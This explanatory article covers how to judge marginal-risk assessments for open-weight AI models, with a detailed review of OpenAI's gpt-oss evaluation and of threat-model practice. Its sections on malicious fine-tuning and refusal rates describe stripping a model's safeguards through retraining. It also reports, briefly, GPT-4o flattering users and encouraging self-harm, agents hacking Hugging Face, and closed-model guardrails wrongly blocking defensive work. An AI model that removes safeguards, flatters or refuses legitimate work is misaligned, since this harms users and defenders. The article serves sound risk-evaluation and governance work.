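# Judging the marginal-risk assessments published with open-weight AI models

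## What a marginal-risk assessment is

A marginal-risk assessment is a published analysis in which an AI developer estimates how much risk releasing a model would add, given what people can already do with existing models and other tools. These assessments matter most for open-weight models, whose trained parameters anyone can download, run and modify. Developers usually argue that the new model is not much more dangerous than what is already available, so releasing it changes little. This argument can be sound, but it can also merely suit the developer, and most readers have only the published document to judge it by.

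### Open weights

An AI model uses its weights, a very large set of numbers learned in training, to turn an input into an output. A company can keep the weights private and let people use the model through an app or an API (application programming interface), through which other software sends requests to the company's servers. If it publishes the weights, it gives people the model itself. People often call such a release "open source", though most leave out the training code and data (*International AI Safety Report 2026*).

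No one can recall a model once its weights are published. *Open Technical Problems in Open-Weight AI Model Risk Management* (Casper, O'Brien and colleagues, 2026) compares two OpenAI releases from 2025. In April, OpenAI updated GPT-4o, a closed model, and went back to the old version after outside evaluators found that the new one flattered users excessively and encouraged self-harm. It had no such option with gpt-oss-120b, an open-weight model with over three million downloads a month from the hosting site Hugging Face. A hosting site can delete its own copy, which deters casual users, but it can't delete the copies people have already downloaded.

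The developer also cannot see how people use the model on their own hardware, because it receives no record of that use. In 2026 Anthropic disclosed that people had used its closed model Claude in ways that could support biological weapons development, and said that it had banned and reported accounts. CBS News explained in *Open-weight AI models are more vulnerable to manipulation and can lack oversight* that Anthropic could do this partly because it oversees the system Claude runs on.

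Anyone who runs an open-weight model can also leave off the filters that screen requests and answers, because these safeguards sit outside the model. Refusals that the developer trained into the weights are harder to remove, but not much harder. *A Multi-Tiered AI Accessibility Model (MAIAM)* (2026) cites an experiment in which researchers undid the safety training of Meta's Llama 2-Chat 70B for under $200 of computing by fine-tuning it, which means training a finished model further on new examples. Doing this to the largest models costs more. In *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework*, Tse, Galeev and colleagues (2026) expect this kind of misuse at the frontier to come mostly from well-resourced actors, because running and retraining the largest open-weight models takes substantial hardware and skill.

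Analysis before release matters more for an open-weight model than for a closed one. A developer that misjudges a closed model can patch or withdraw it, but a mistake about an open-weight model is permanent, and the developer may never find out how people exploited it. A determined attacker will also use a version without refusals, so tests with the refusals intact don't measure what that attacker could do.

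### A subtraction, with invented numbers

Risk here means expected harm: the probability of each bad outcome multiplied by its severity, added up over some period. *CENTRY* (2026), a paper on estimating AI risk, uses this definition, which builds on the one used by the US standards institute NIST. Marginal risk is then a difference between two worlds:

marginal risk = expected harm with the release − expected harm without it

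As an example with made-up numbers, suppose that criminal gangs attack hospital computer systems and each successful attack costs $2 million.

| World (invented figures) | Gangs that try per year | Success rate | Expected harm per year |
|---|---|---|---|
| No AI at all | 200 | 2% | $8 million |
| Existing AI models only | 200 | 5% | $20 million |
| Existing models plus the new release | 250 | 6% | $30 million |

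The marginal risk of the release is $30 million minus $20 million, or $10 million a year. Of that, $4 million comes from the original 200 gangs, whose success rate rises only slightly with the new model, from 5% to 6%. The other $6 million comes from 50 gangs that would not have tried without it. A test that measured only how much better each attacker gets would miss more than half of the added harm.

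The marginal risk also depends on the baseline the analyst subtracts. Against a world without AI, it is $22 million. Another baseline gives a different figure. Both figures are legitimate, but a document that gives one without naming its baseline is not very informative. *Distinguishing Pre-AI and Post-AI Baselines in Marginal Risk Reporting* (2025) finds that developers' safety policies are inconsistent on this point.

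Absolute risk is the total risk that a capability poses, whatever else is already available. In the last row, it is $30 million. Absolute risk can be high even when marginal risk is zero. For example, if a rival had published an equally good model the week before, the harm to hospitals would be $30 million with or without the new release.

*On the Societal Impact of Open Foundation Models* (Kapoor, Bommasani and colleagues, 2024) defines the marginal risk of open models as the extent to which they increase the risk of intentional misuse beyond closed models or older technology such as web search. Some readers took "marginal" to mean that the risk is small. The researchers replied that they meant a comparison and had not called the risk low, and that they proposed a framework because the risk needed to be worked out.

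Marginal risk can be negative, since a release may help defenders more than attackers. CBS News reported that after OpenAI's agents hacked into Hugging Face in 2026, Hugging Face used open-weight models to investigate because the guardrails on leading closed models had misclassified the work as an attack and blocked it.

*Risk thresholds for frontier AI* (2024) recommends stating an increase in risk as an amount of harm rather than as a percentage, because a 5% rise in deaths from heart attacks is far worse than a 5% rise in deaths from shark attacks.

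Developers assess marginal risk instead of absolute risk mostly because absolute risk is harder to estimate. Catastrophes are rare and depend heavily on circumstances, so there is little data for estimating their probability, but comparisons can still be meaningful when the underlying probabilities are unknown. *Assessing Risk Relative to Competitors* (Williams, Dreksler and colleagues, 2025) gives this explanation, and it fits the example, since a developer might have no idea how many gangs there are and still find out roughly whether its model changes their success rate. The drawback is that the measured part can end up being treated as the whole calculation.

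Official support for judging openness by marginal risk has weakened a little. The *International AI Safety Report* (2025) described a "high-level consensus" that this was the right approach. The 2026 edition calls it one approach, says it is complex in practice, and adds that small increases in risk can accumulate over successive releases.

### The six steps

Kapoor, Bommasani and colleagues adapted their framework from threat modelling in computer security and tried it on two kinds of misuse: finding software vulnerabilities automatically, and turning images of people into sexual ones without their consent.

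The analyst begins with *threat identification*, which means naming the misuse, how someone would carry it out, who might do it, and what resources they have. A lone hacker and a state agency use different methods. For the altered images, the likely culprits are individuals and online groups who target public figures and people they know.

The next part is *existing risk*, the level of harm that would exist without open models. Attackers have long had software that finds vulnerabilities, some of it free. People have made fake sexual images in Photoshop for years, and a single Telegram bot produced more than 100,000 of them with older techniques.

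A marginal-risk assessment should also account for *existing defences*. Organisations layer their security so that one flaw does not expose everything, and they pay outsiders to report bugs. The non-profit Stop NCII coordinates takedowns of non-consensual intimate images across platforms, which helps on the big sites but does little on anonymous ones.

The analyst can then look for *evidence of marginal risk*. In early 2024, Kapoor and colleagues knew of no evidence that malicious users had succeeded in using open models for vulnerability detection. They also doubted that a closed model would be much safer here, because an attacker's request to find a flaw looks much like a defender's. For the images, however, there were already real victims. Users could fine-tune an open model to depict a particular person, and non-experts could then use the result.

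*Ease of defending against the new risk* covers what society can do after the model is released. Defenders can also use language models to find and patch software flaws. Image generators run on an ordinary phone or laptop, so their spread can't be stopped, but acting against the specially tailored versions and the sites that distribute the pictures could still work.

The last part of the assessment is *uncertainty and assumptions*. The conclusion about vulnerability detection depended on defenders keeping better access to the best tools and investing in them, and on the balance between attack and defence not shifting dramatically. Those assumptions date from February 2024, so anyone reusing the conclusion now would have to check each one again.

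The researchers found low marginal risk for vulnerability detection and considerable marginal risk for the images. This counts in the framework's favour, because it shows that comparing a model with everything already available does not excuse every release. The framework is also demanding. The researchers graded seven earlier studies against it and found six incomplete.

Some of the framework's limits are deliberate. It covers only known kinds of intentional misuse, not accidents or dangers nobody has thought of yet. It also does not weigh risks against benefits, and Kapoor and colleagues state that it is not a complete method for deciding whether to release a model.

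### How the US government took it up

A 2023 executive order required a report to the President on models with widely available weights. The National Telecommunications and Information Administration (NTIA), an agency of the Department of Commerce, published the report in 2024 and built it around marginal risk, as public commenters had generally urged. Some commenters had an obvious interest in this approach, such as Meta, which publishes open-weight models, but the Johns Hopkins Center for Health Security also asked the agency to consider risk beyond that posed by older technology.

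The NTIA set a stricter test than the one in the academic paper. It counted a risk as marginal only if all of the following held:

- The risk is greater when the weights are widely available than when they are not.
- It is greater than the risk from non-AI technology, such as search engines, and from AI models too small to fall under the order.
- It comes from future releases, over and above the weights already in circulation.

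Under this test, a danger that open and closed models pose equally is not marginal, however large it is. That makes some sense for an agency deciding whether to restrict open weights specifically, but it would be a poor reason for a developer to worry less. The report warns that the existence of other unsafe systems does not make it wise to distribute one more. Of the test's conditions, the one about weights already in circulation applies most directly to a developer's decision about a single model.

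The agency also acknowledged that researchers mostly study models that are already out, so proof that a release was dangerous may come only afterward. In *Risks and Benefits of Dual-Use Foundation Models with Widely Available Model Weights*, a chapter of the same report, it called quantifying marginal risk "extremely difficult". It proposed watching leading indicators, such as what the best closed models can do, because open models tend to catch up within months or years. According to the summary in *A Multi-Tiered AI Accessibility Model (MAIAM)*, the agency concluded that the evidence did not yet justify restricting open weights and that the government should build the capacity to monitor them and act later.

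### Where the assessments appear, and what to ask of them

Marginal-risk assessments have no standard form. A developer may put its assessment in a model card (the document that describes a model's technical details, intended uses and test results), in a technical paper, or in a blog post on the day of release. OpenAI chose a paper for gpt-oss. *Estimating Worst-Case Frontier Risks of Open-Weight LLMs* (Wallace, Watkins and colleagues, 2025) compares the model with open and closed rivals and reports that the results contributed to the decision to release it. Other developers publish much less. According to *Can open-weight models ever be safe?* (Özcan, Petropoulos and Reddel, 2025), DeepSeek and Alibaba released models of similar ability within weeks without presenting comparable evaluations.

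Readers easily confuse a marginal-risk assessment with a company's safety framework. The framework sets standing rules for all of the company's models, and an assessment applies such a rule to one model. Williams and colleagues counted thirteen organisations with published frameworks by October 2025, at least six of which referred in some way to risk relative to competitors' models.

Readers of these assessments include businesses choosing a model to build on and officials deciding whether a release calls for any response. Some outsiders systematically grade developers' documents and practices. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025) marked Google DeepMind down for allowing comparisons with competitors to justify deployment. *Open-Weight AI Models Require Proportional Evaluation Approaches* (2026), by Paskov, Rodriguez and colleagues at the research organisation RAND,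 reviewed how developers test open-weight models and found that only one of 37 model families met all four of its criteria.

Someone rating a marginal-risk assessment can get most of the way with five questions.

1. Does it contain threat models? A threat model is a stated account of who would cause which harm, with what resources, by which steps. "Misuse in biology" is a topic and does not qualify.
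2. Does it compare the new model with existing ones? Each model or tool used for this is a comparator, and the choice matters a great deal, because a weak comparator makes the new model look dangerous and a strong one makes it look harmless.
3. Does it compare people who have the model with people working without AI? The improvement in their performance is called uplift, and without a non-AI baseline nobody can tell how much of the danger was there before any of these models existed.
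4. Does it report how uncertain the estimate is, and which assumptions would overturn the conclusion if they turned out to be false?
5. Does it name withholding conditions, meaning results or circumstances, stated in advance, under which the developer would not have published the weights? The six-step framework has no such step, because it stops short of the release decision. A developer cannot stop short of it, and if no result would have kept the weights private, the tests had no bearing on the decision.

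## OpenAI's assessment of gpt-oss, from start to finish

OpenAI published its assessment of gpt-oss on 5 August 2025, the day it released the model. gpt-oss is no longer near the frontier, so its exact scores matter little to anyone choosing a model today. But the paper by Wallace and colleagues is still good to practise on, because the researchers stated their assumptions, ran the comparisons and admitted most of the weaknesses themselves. OpenAI's *gpt-oss-120b & gpt-oss-20b Model Card* (2025) covers the same tests more briefly and adds what outside reviewers recommended.

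Wallace and colleagues retrained the larger of the two gpt-oss models as an attacker might, then evaluated the retrained model. Developers of earlier open-weight models had mostly estimated harm by reporting how often the model refused unsafe requests, which reveals little about the harm an attacker could do after removing the refusals.

### The two questions and the attacker

The researchers asked:

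1. How capable is gpt-oss compared with existing models, and does it push the frontier in biology or cybersecurity?
2. How much could stronger elicitation (more effort to draw out the model's full ability) raise its test scores, and how easily could someone do this after the release?

OpenAI uses its Preparedness Framework, a company policy on capabilities that could cause severe harm, to decide whether to release a model. The researchers did not set out to make that decision for gpt-oss. Under the framework, a model reaches the High level in biology if it gives novices meaningful help in creating known biological threats, beyond what they could get without it. OpenAI's Safety Advisory Group reviewed the tests and concluded that gpt-oss-120b stayed below High even after malicious fine-tuning.

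OpenAI therefore made an absolute-risk claim, that the model is below High, and a marginal-risk claim, that it adds little to what existing open-weight models can do. The two claims rest on different evidence, and either could be wrong while the other is right.

The assessment assumes an attacker who knows machine learning, can collect specialist data, has good infrastructure for reinforcement learning (training a model by rewarding desired outputs), and can spend a seven-figure dollar sum on computing. But the attacker cannot build a model as good as gpt-oss from scratch. Someone who could train an equivalent model would not need to download this one, so the assessment would have little point without this condition.

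The Preparedness Framework tracks three kinds of capability: biology and chemistry, cybersecurity, and AI self-improvement (speeding up AI research). Wallace and colleagues left out self-improvement because they judged gpt-oss to be far from High there. To reach High, a model must help as much as giving every OpenAI researcher a very good mid-career engineer as an assistant. They also doubted that some extra fine-tuning would help much, because gpt-oss had already been trained extensively on software and research tasks. OpenAI did run self-improvement tests on the model without this fine-tuning, and its closed models o3 and o4-mini still scored highest. Those results make the omission reasonable, but it still rests on an untested judgement about what fine-tuning could do.

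### Malicious fine-tuning

The researchers first retrained the model to comply with unsafe requests, rewarding it for doing so until it refused almost none of them. Its general ability stayed intact. Then they tried to make it as capable as possible in each dangerous field. For biology, they trained it on specialist material and on using a web browser. For cybersecurity, they had it practise solving hacking puzzles with a command line and a browser. They used the reinforcement-learning system that OpenAI uses to train its own reasoning models, so the attempt was probably better than most attackers could manage. They published only an outline of the procedure and kept the retrained weights private.

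The researchers also checked one of OpenAI's precautions. OpenAI had cut certain biology data in the model's original training by about half. To see whether this had made the model less capable, the researchers compared gpt-oss with o4-mini, a model of similar general ability trained without the same cut, after removing the refusals from both. The two did about equally well on biology. The researchers deserve some credit for reporting that the cut had no substantial effect, rather than just listing it as a safeguard.

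### The comparators

| Model | Weights | How the researchers ran it |
|---|---|---|
| gpt-oss-120b | Open | As released, with refusals removed, and after full malicious fine-tuning |
| DeepSeek R1-0528, Kimi K2, Qwen3 Thinking | Open | As published, without malicious fine-tuning; in OpenAI's own biology tests, without browsing and with prompts that get around refusals |
| Perplexity Deep Research | Commercial product, apparently based on DeepSeek R1 | As a rough estimate of what browsing would add to an open model |
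| OpenAI o3 | Closed | In biology, a version without refusals and with browsing; in cybersecurity, the ordinary public version |

o3 served two purposes. The version without refusals stood in for what an attacker might get out of a closed model by tricking it, or by splitting a harmful request into innocent-looking pieces. It also marked a level: OpenAI had judged o3 to be below High, so a model that scored below o3 was presumably below High too. ChatGPT Agent, a newer OpenAI product, could not have done this job in biology, because OpenAI was already treating it as High.

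OpenAI began with DeepSeek R1-0528 as the main open model for comparison, then added Qwen3 Thinking and Kimi K2 when they came out during the assessment. According to the model card, the comparisons with these two newer models confirmed that gpt-oss did not significantly advance the state of the art. OpenAI's conclusion about marginal risk therefore depended partly on what two other companies released that summer.

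In cybersecurity, the researchers compared gpt-oss only with o3. They ran none of the other open-weight models on the hacking tests, so the paper has no direct evidence on whether gpt-oss was ahead of them in this area. The comparison with o3 is still informative because o3 was publicly available and refused only 0.7% of the cybersecurity tasks, although OpenAI can monitor o3's users and ban them.

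### Biology: good at questions, poor at the bench

Most of the biology tests are proxy evaluations, harmless tests that stand in for a dangerous ability. OpenAI's own four, with its figures for human experts, were these:

| Test | What it measures | Expert score | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gryphon Free Response | Long written answers about the stages of creating a biological threat | About 20% | The fine-tuned model beat the experts; the released model scored about 0% because it refused |
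| Tacit Knowledge and Troubleshooting | Multiple-choice questions on know-how that people rarely write down | 80% for the experts' most common answer; 63% for an expert at the 80th percentile | All models scored between the two |
| ProtocolQA Open-Ended | Finding errors in published laboratory procedures | 54%, with a median of 42% | All models scored below the median |
| TroubleshootingBench | Finding errors in unpublished laboratory procedures | 36.4% at the 80th percentile | All models scored below this |

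The models were strong on written knowledge but weak at working out why an experiment had failed. Fine-tuning improved the biology scores substantially, partly because the model stopped refusing, but extra training aimed at debugging procedures did not bring it up to expert level.

The paper describes the 54% baseline for ProtocolQA as the score of an expert at the 80th percentile, but the model card describes it as a consensus of experts. This discrepancy doesn't affect the result here, because every model also scored below the median.

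In the paper, fine-tuned gpt-oss scored one point higher than o3 on the tacit-knowledge test and lower on the other three tests. In the model card, o3 scored higher on all four. The difference may be because the paper's results are for a near-final version of gpt-oss and the card's are for the released one, but a one-point gap could also easily be due to chance.

Fine-tuned gpt-oss was generally the most capable of the open models. It was about level with Kimi K2 on tacit knowledge, slightly ahead of DeepSeek R1-0528 on ProtocolQA, and not clearly different from any of the three other open models on the long written answers. On TroubleshootingBench, however, gpt-oss did significantly better than the other open models both before and after fine-tuning. OpenAI's experts wrote that test from procedures they had used in their own laboratories and that were not available online, so memorised answers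 are unlikely to explain the result. This result is the paper's best evidence that gpt-oss added to what open models could already do in biology.

### SecureBio's tests

OpenAI also had SecureBio, a non-profit that works on risks from biotechnology, test gpt-oss. The four automated tests covered human pathogens, molecular biology, virology troubleshooting and rare expert-level knowledge. On average, the fine-tuned model scored about the same as o3 and roughly 3 to 5 points higher than DeepSeek R1-0528 with browsing. The virology test had 101 questions, so a gap of that size there would be three to five questions.

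These results exclude Kimi K2 and Qwen3 Thinking, which came out after SecureBio had finished its analysis. OpenAI ran its own follow-up tests on both models and reported that they were competitive with fine-tuned gpt-oss. In the external results, then, gpt-oss scored higher than the only other open model covered, and the evidence that other open models had caught up came only from OpenAI. OpenAI also conceded that the browsing set-up for DeepSeek R1-0528 introduced some uncertainty. If that set-up worked badly, the true gap was smaller than 3 to 5 points.

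These tests also give an idea of how much models have improved. In April 2026, SecureBio ran the same four tests on a pre-release version of OpenAI's GPT-5.5, which scored higher on virology than any other model SecureBio had tested.

### Cybersecurity: no success without hints

The researchers used two kinds of hacking test. In a capture-the-flag challenge, the model has to break into a deliberately vulnerable program and retrieve hidden text. In a cyber range, it has to plan and carry out a multi-step attack on a simulated network.

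OpenAI trained gpt-oss on 264 of the easier capture-the-flag challenges and kept the professional-level ones for the final test. The model's score on the professional-level challenges improved slightly, by less than the margin of error, and stayed three percentage points below o3's, according to the model card.

Every model scored zero on the five cyber ranges without hints. The paper implies that models had some success with hints, but according to the card, none solved any scenario. Different versions of gpt-oss can't fully explain this discrepancy, because both statements also cover o3. Either way, the models did poorly on the ranges. The researchers had no human baseline in cybersecurity but expected that a professional could solve all five ranges and most of the capture-the-flag challenges.

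Fine-tuning did so little here partly because gpt-oss had never refused these tasks, so removing refusals gained nothing. Browsing didn't help either, because the model didn't try to browse in 74% of its runs and found something useful in 4%. It failed mostly through basic mistakes, such as misjudging time limits, misusing its tools, and giving up too early on approaches that were working.

The researchers tried three further methods of elicitation, and none added more than four percentage points. They also estimated what sheer persistence would achieve, using a formula for the percentage of challenges that a model solves at least once in *k* attempts:

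pass@k = 100 × (1 − (1 − p)^(k^α))

Here *p* is the chance of success on one attempt, and α adjusts for similarity between attempts. If every attempt were independent, α would be 1, and this would be the ordinary formula for the chance of at least one success in *k* tries. A model that keeps making the same mistake has an α below 1, so each extra attempt adds less. The researchers fitted the curve to their results and estimated that gpt-oss would need 367 attempts to solve 75% of the professional challenges.

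They thought this many attempts would deter an attacker who has to stay unnoticed on a live system, but might be feasible for a well-resourced attacker working in private, such as one searching open-source code for flaws. The paper assumes a well-resourced attacker, so the estimate isn't very reassuring for attacks carried out in private.

The paper places all existing frontier models solidly below High in cybersecurity. Within four months, that assessment was nearly out of date. In December 2025, OpenAI warned that its upcoming models would probably pose a "high" risk, according to Axios' *New OpenAI models likely pose "high" cybersecurity risk, company says* (2025).

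### How well the conclusion holds up

Wallace and colleagues concluded that the marginal risk of the release was small, but also wrote that the release might contribute "a small amount of net-new biorisk capabilities". These statements are compatible, but someone who remembers only the first will think the release less risky than the researchers did.

OpenAI also changed the wording of its conclusion. In its launch summary, OpenAI answered "no" to the question of whether gpt-oss would significantly advance biological capabilities in open models. Its reason was that on most tests at least one existing open model, run as published, nearly matched the *fine-tuned* gpt-oss. In a later version of the model card, OpenAI called a significant advance "unlikely", because another open model scored at or near gpt-oss-120b on most tests. The paper states that its own version of this comparison uses the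 *released* gpt-oss without browsing. To say that a model nearly matches the fine-tuned gpt-oss is a much stronger claim than to say that it nearly matches the released one.

Neither comparison is quite right. Comparing fine-tuned gpt-oss with the original versions of its rivals makes gpt-oss look more dangerous than it is, since an attacker could fine-tune the rivals too. Comparing the original versions of all the models is fairer, but it leaves out the attacker the assessment was meant to address. The researchers lacked the capacity to fine-tune every model, and they acknowledge that they underestimate the rivals' worst case. They point out that most of the differences in set-up favour gpt-oss, so a rival that still scores higher is probably more capable. This reasoning is sound, but it doesn't help where gpt-oss scored higher, as on TroubleshootingBench, because the lead could come from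 the model or from the better set-up. The set-up can't explain all of that lead, though, since the original gpt-oss was also ahead there.

Other limits may have had the opposite effect, leading the researchers to underestimate what gpt-oss itself can do. Their training data was fairly small and patchy, with no examples of real undiscovered software flaws. They used simple tools, although other research had found that letting a model delegate tasks to copies of itself can improve performance. Someone might also restore the dangerous knowledge that OpenAI had filtered out. These limits mainly cast doubt on the claim that the model is below High. They matter less for the claim about marginal risk, because better elicitation would presumably work on the rivals too.

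The results are also noisy. Some confidence intervals were several percentage points wide, especially in cybersecurity, and the researchers admit that this makes it hard to tell whether two models are really comparable. The differences in this paper are so small that the data often can't support a stronger conclusion than "about the same."

The researchers also treated test scores as the only thing that affects marginal risk, though they mention that models can differ in how easy they are to run or fine-tune and in how often they make things up. These differences could matter a good deal, because a cheap and convenient model could attract new attackers, like the extra gangs in the hospital example, without scoring any higher than its rivals. The researchers don't estimate this effect, but they do caution that a series of small steps could add up to a dangerous level.

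The evidence indicates that in August 2025 gpt-oss was roughly level with the best open-weight models in biology, and perhaps a little ahead. In cybersecurity it was no better than o3, and how it compared with other open models was unknown. "Small" is a fair summary of the biology scores, but nobody measured how the scores relate to actual harm.

### What the outside reviewers asked for

Before the release, OpenAI showed a draft of the method to METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI models, and to SecureBio and the computer scientist Daniel Kang. The reviewers made 22 recommendations, and OpenAI acted on 11, including 9 of the 12 marked as high urgency. It changed the experiment by adding training data on debugging laboratory procedures, building a new test with unpublished procedures (TroubleshootingBench), and updating an old virology test. It also explained its expert baselines and refusal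 rates more clearly in the write-up.

In the model card, OpenAI gave its reasons for turning down the other three high-urgency items:

- The reviewers wanted every test rerun with a method that generates several answers and keeps the best. OpenAI had tried this in places and expected little gain from doing it everywhere.
- They suggested dropping ProtocolQA from the criteria for High, because it covers real troubleshooting imperfectly. OpenAI kept it, arguing that it measured something no other test did.
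- They asked how much an open model could add by answering the questions that closed models refuse. OpenAI replied that closed models rarely refuse the harmless proxy tests, so the exercise would reveal little about real malicious tasks.

The last of these was central to marginal risk, because an attacker can use a strong closed model for most of a project and turn to an open one only where the closed model refuses. OpenAI's answer is fair about the tests it had, but it means those tests could not measure one of the more plausible ways an open model adds risk. OpenAI did not explain why it passed over the remaining eight recommendations.

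METR (2025) published its account of the review in October, under a nondisclosure agreement that required OpenAI to approve the text. At OpenAI's request, METR removed a reference to differences between the draft and the published paper, but it reported that its conclusions had not changed. OpenAI had also limited METR's recommendations to those that concerned elicitation or extra tests, bore on catastrophic risk, and were feasible within 14 business days. The early results that METR saw came from o4-mini, not gpt-oss. OpenAI did not ask METR to consider attackers with more resources than the paper assumes, or a case such as a biology start-up that heavily retrains the model and publishes the result for others to build on. METR did not assess whether releasing the weights was a good idea, so its involvement is not an endorsement of the release.

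METR had made 17 recommendations, six of them high-urgency. It judged that OpenAI had implemented five of those six and only partly addressed the other, which asked for clear criteria for High. In the model card, OpenAI lists clarifying those criteria as implemented. METR disagreed because OpenAI had still not published the scores a model would need, or the expert baselines it would have to beat, to count as High.

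This matters because OpenAI's case that gpt-oss was below High relied heavily on comparing it with o3, and METR noted that o3 had already exceeded the expert baselines on three of four biology tests. o3 fell short on ProtocolQA and, later, on TroubleshootingBench. When METR raised the matter again after publication, OpenAI replied that it had "internal pre-registered thresholds" for biology and chemistry, but it did not share the thresholds, the reasoning behind them, or how it had registered them. Readers can check that gpt-oss mostly scored below o3, but they have to take OpenAI's word that o3 was below High.

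## Checking the threat models

Wallace and colleagues described the attacker they had in mind, so a reader can dispute their choice. A reader can't do this with a sentence such as "the model was tested for CBRN risk" (chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear), because it doesn't specify an attacker, a route to harm or a result that would have worried the developer.

It also treats chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear risks as one. *A Threshold Exceedance Framework for CBRN Uplift Evaluation in Frontier Language Models* (2026) describes a controlled experiment in which the model's uplift was most concerning for radiological risk and least concerning for biology. The model's scientific uplift also often differed from its operational uplift. Scientific help matters more for chemical and biological weapons, while operational help matters more for nuclear smuggling. Another model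 might have a different profile, but a developer that tested only biology would have missed this model's most concerning uplift.

### From a vague sentence to a testable one

A threat model is specific enough if an outsider could use it to design a test and know which result would contradict the developer's claims. This requires six pieces of information. The example here is invented and deliberately general.

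| Part | Invented example |
|---|---|
| Actor | A group of three people with no state behind them |
| Skill and money | Undergraduate biology, $50,000 and one year |
| Steps to harm | Planning, getting materials, production, release |
| Step the model would make easier | Working out why a laboratory procedure failed |
| Defences in the way | Suppliers who check their customers and orders |
| Scale of harm | Up to a few hundred deaths |

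The developer can now replace the vague sentence with a specific claim: "With its refusals removed, the model is no better than existing open-weight models at helping people with undergraduate-level knowledge of biology find out why a laboratory procedure failed." An evaluator could test whether this is true.

Tse and colleagues recommend paying particular attention to "bottleneck capabilities", the ones that most directly determine whether someone can cause the harm. In the earlier example, if most gangs that attack hospitals fail because they can't get into the network, a model that writes better ransom notes hardly changes the risk, however well it does on a writing test.

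A rater can borrow the lists of attack steps that security specialists use. The defence company Lockheed Martin divides a cyberattack into seven stages, from scouting the target to achieving the attacker's final aim. *Toward a Threat Actor Profiling Taxonomy for Pre-Release Risk Management* (Zhang, 2026) points out that such lists describe what past attackers did, so they are less suited to predicting what people might do with a new model.

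Developers often leave existing defences out of their threat models. Kapoor and colleagues criticised a 2023 biosecurity study for not mentioning controls on raw materials or on benchtop machines that make DNA. A strong control can stop an attacker whatever information the model provides. But if the model helps people get around the control, that is the step to test.

The *Code World Model Preparedness Report* (2026), on an open-weight coding model, gives a decent but incomplete account of its threat model. Its conclusion concerns two catastrophic outcomes, CB1 and CB2, and its chemical and biological tests cover two abilities, knowledge and experimental design. The developer also acknowledges that other abilities could help an attacker. Readers can therefore see what the developer measured and what it left out, if they can find out what CB1 and CB2 mean.

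A developer can reasonably keep parts of a biological threat model private. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* asks companies to publish a risk model for every domain, but accepts that dangerous details must be removed first. The attacker's education, budget and deadline are not dangerous details, so secrecy is a poor reason to omit them.

A clear threat model doesn't establish marginal risk. Of the seven studies that Kapoor and colleagues graded, six identified the threat clearly, but only one of those six gave full evidence that open models made it worse. The seventh, on cybersecurity, described malware creation in very broad terms and didn't clearly identify the attackers.

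### Who the attacker is

Two evaluators could read "novice" and "well-resourced" very differently. Zhang proposes describing an attacker by six attributes: technical skill, knowledge of the field, organisation, infrastructure, money and time. He also collected the descriptions of attackers in twelve developers' safety policies. The AI company Magic gave the most precise description, a malicious actor at the level of a talented computer science undergraduate who spends three months and $1 million on computing. Amazon's description for CBRN was "a non-subject matter expert". Cohere, NAVER and Nvidia described no attacker at all.

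The details of a threat model affect how an evaluator should run the test. Zhang asks whether a model should get five attempts at a task or a hundred, and the answer depends on how much time and money the attacker has. If the threat model doesn't specify this, a developer can choose whichever number makes the model look safer.

Zhang surveyed standing policies, mostly from developers of closed models. A release document can be more precise than the policy behind it, as OpenAI's was for gpt-oss, so a rater should check both. Zhang notes that major open-weight developers such as DeepSeek and MiniMax have largely not disclosed which attackers they consider, although they have the least control over their models after release.

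Tse and colleagues wrote their framework for Concordia AI, a social enterprise that works on AI safety, and Z.AI, the Chinese developer of the GLM models. They distinguish at least four types of actor by what each can do with the weights:

| Actor type | What they can do |
|---|---|
| Ordinary users | Run the model with existing software and use published tricks to get around refusals, without changing the weights |
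| Skilled developers | Fine-tune or edit the model on a single server with public tools |
| Professional teams | Fine-tune the whole model, edit it and build agents around it |
| Well-resourced actors | Draw on expertise, private data, money and computing comparable to a developer's own |

OpenAI's assumed attacker, with a seven-figure computing budget, belongs near the bottom of this table, among the most capable.

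The types are not independent. A professional team can remove a model's safeguards and publish the result, which ordinary users can then download without the team's skills. Casper and colleagues report that there are already thousands of open-weight text models fine-tuned specifically to disable safeguards.

An assessment has to consider that the person who modifies a model may not be the person who uses it. Amateurs who can't retrain a large model may be able to use a version that experts have modified, so a developer can't conclude from their inability to retrain one that they pose little risk. Testing this threat model properly means giving a novice the modified version.

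An amateur who downloads the modified model does not also get the laboratory experience of the team that modified it. Few individuals own the hardware needed to run the largest models, so the problem is most serious for models small enough to run at home, or when someone hosts the modified version for others.

### Why refusal rates are weak evidence

Developers often report how often their model refuses harmful requests. The American start-up Reflection does so in the abstract of its *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026), which covers its first open-weight model. Beam refuses harmful requests or steers away from them 88.9% of the time and complies with 81.5% of harmless ones. Reporting the second figure is good practice, because a model that refused everything would get a perfect score on the first.

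Both figures describe Beam as Reflection released it, so they don't cover a threat model in which the attacker removes the refusals. With gpt-oss, for example, publishing only the released version's near-zero score on the long biology questions would have made a capable model look harmless.

Better safety training doesn't yet solve the problem. According to the UK AI Security Institute's *Managing risks from increasingly capable open-weight AI systems*, a few dozen training examples can, within minutes, undo current methods for making safeguards resist tampering. Tse and colleagues note that the model can be made to write these examples, so an attacker may not have to collect them. The institute considers it crucial to test an open-weight model's worst-case capabilities after adversarial fine-tuning.

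Tse and colleagues also cite evidence that removing a model's safeguards increases its dangerous capability more when the model is larger. If so, refusal rates are least informative for the largest models, whose risks matter most.

Refusal results still have some value for assessing accidental harm, use by unsophisticated people who don't modify the model, and use by businesses that host it unchanged. Even for these cases, a rater should look for results by type of harm, because an average like Beam's can hide one type that the model handles badly. Reflection also assessed Beam's dangerous capabilities separately, but someone who read only the abstract would not know that.

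### Which harms the document should cover

A rater can work out which harms are relevant from the model's inputs, outputs and tools. Beam handles only text, according to Mynavi News' *米Reflection、オープンウェイトAI「Beam」発表 中国製モデルに推論効率で挑む* (2026), so its developer, Reflection, has a good reason to leave out image and voice generation. Reflection built Beam for coding and for agent tasks, in which a model uses tools to carry out a series of actions, so leaving out cyberattacks would have been hard to defend. A text-only model can still do harm in other ways, such as by writing scam messages, and Reflection ran child-safety evaluations on Beam.

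A finding of low marginal risk in biology does not help in assessing a model that generates images. In early 2024, Kapoor and colleagues pointed out that information about dangerous pathogens was already on the internet, and that access to information might not be the main obstacle to an attack. But they found considerable marginal risk for sexual images of people made without their consent. Much of the difference comes from the steps needed to cause harm. Someone with biological information still has to succeed in a laboratory, while an image model makes the harmful product itself, and its user may need no particular skill.

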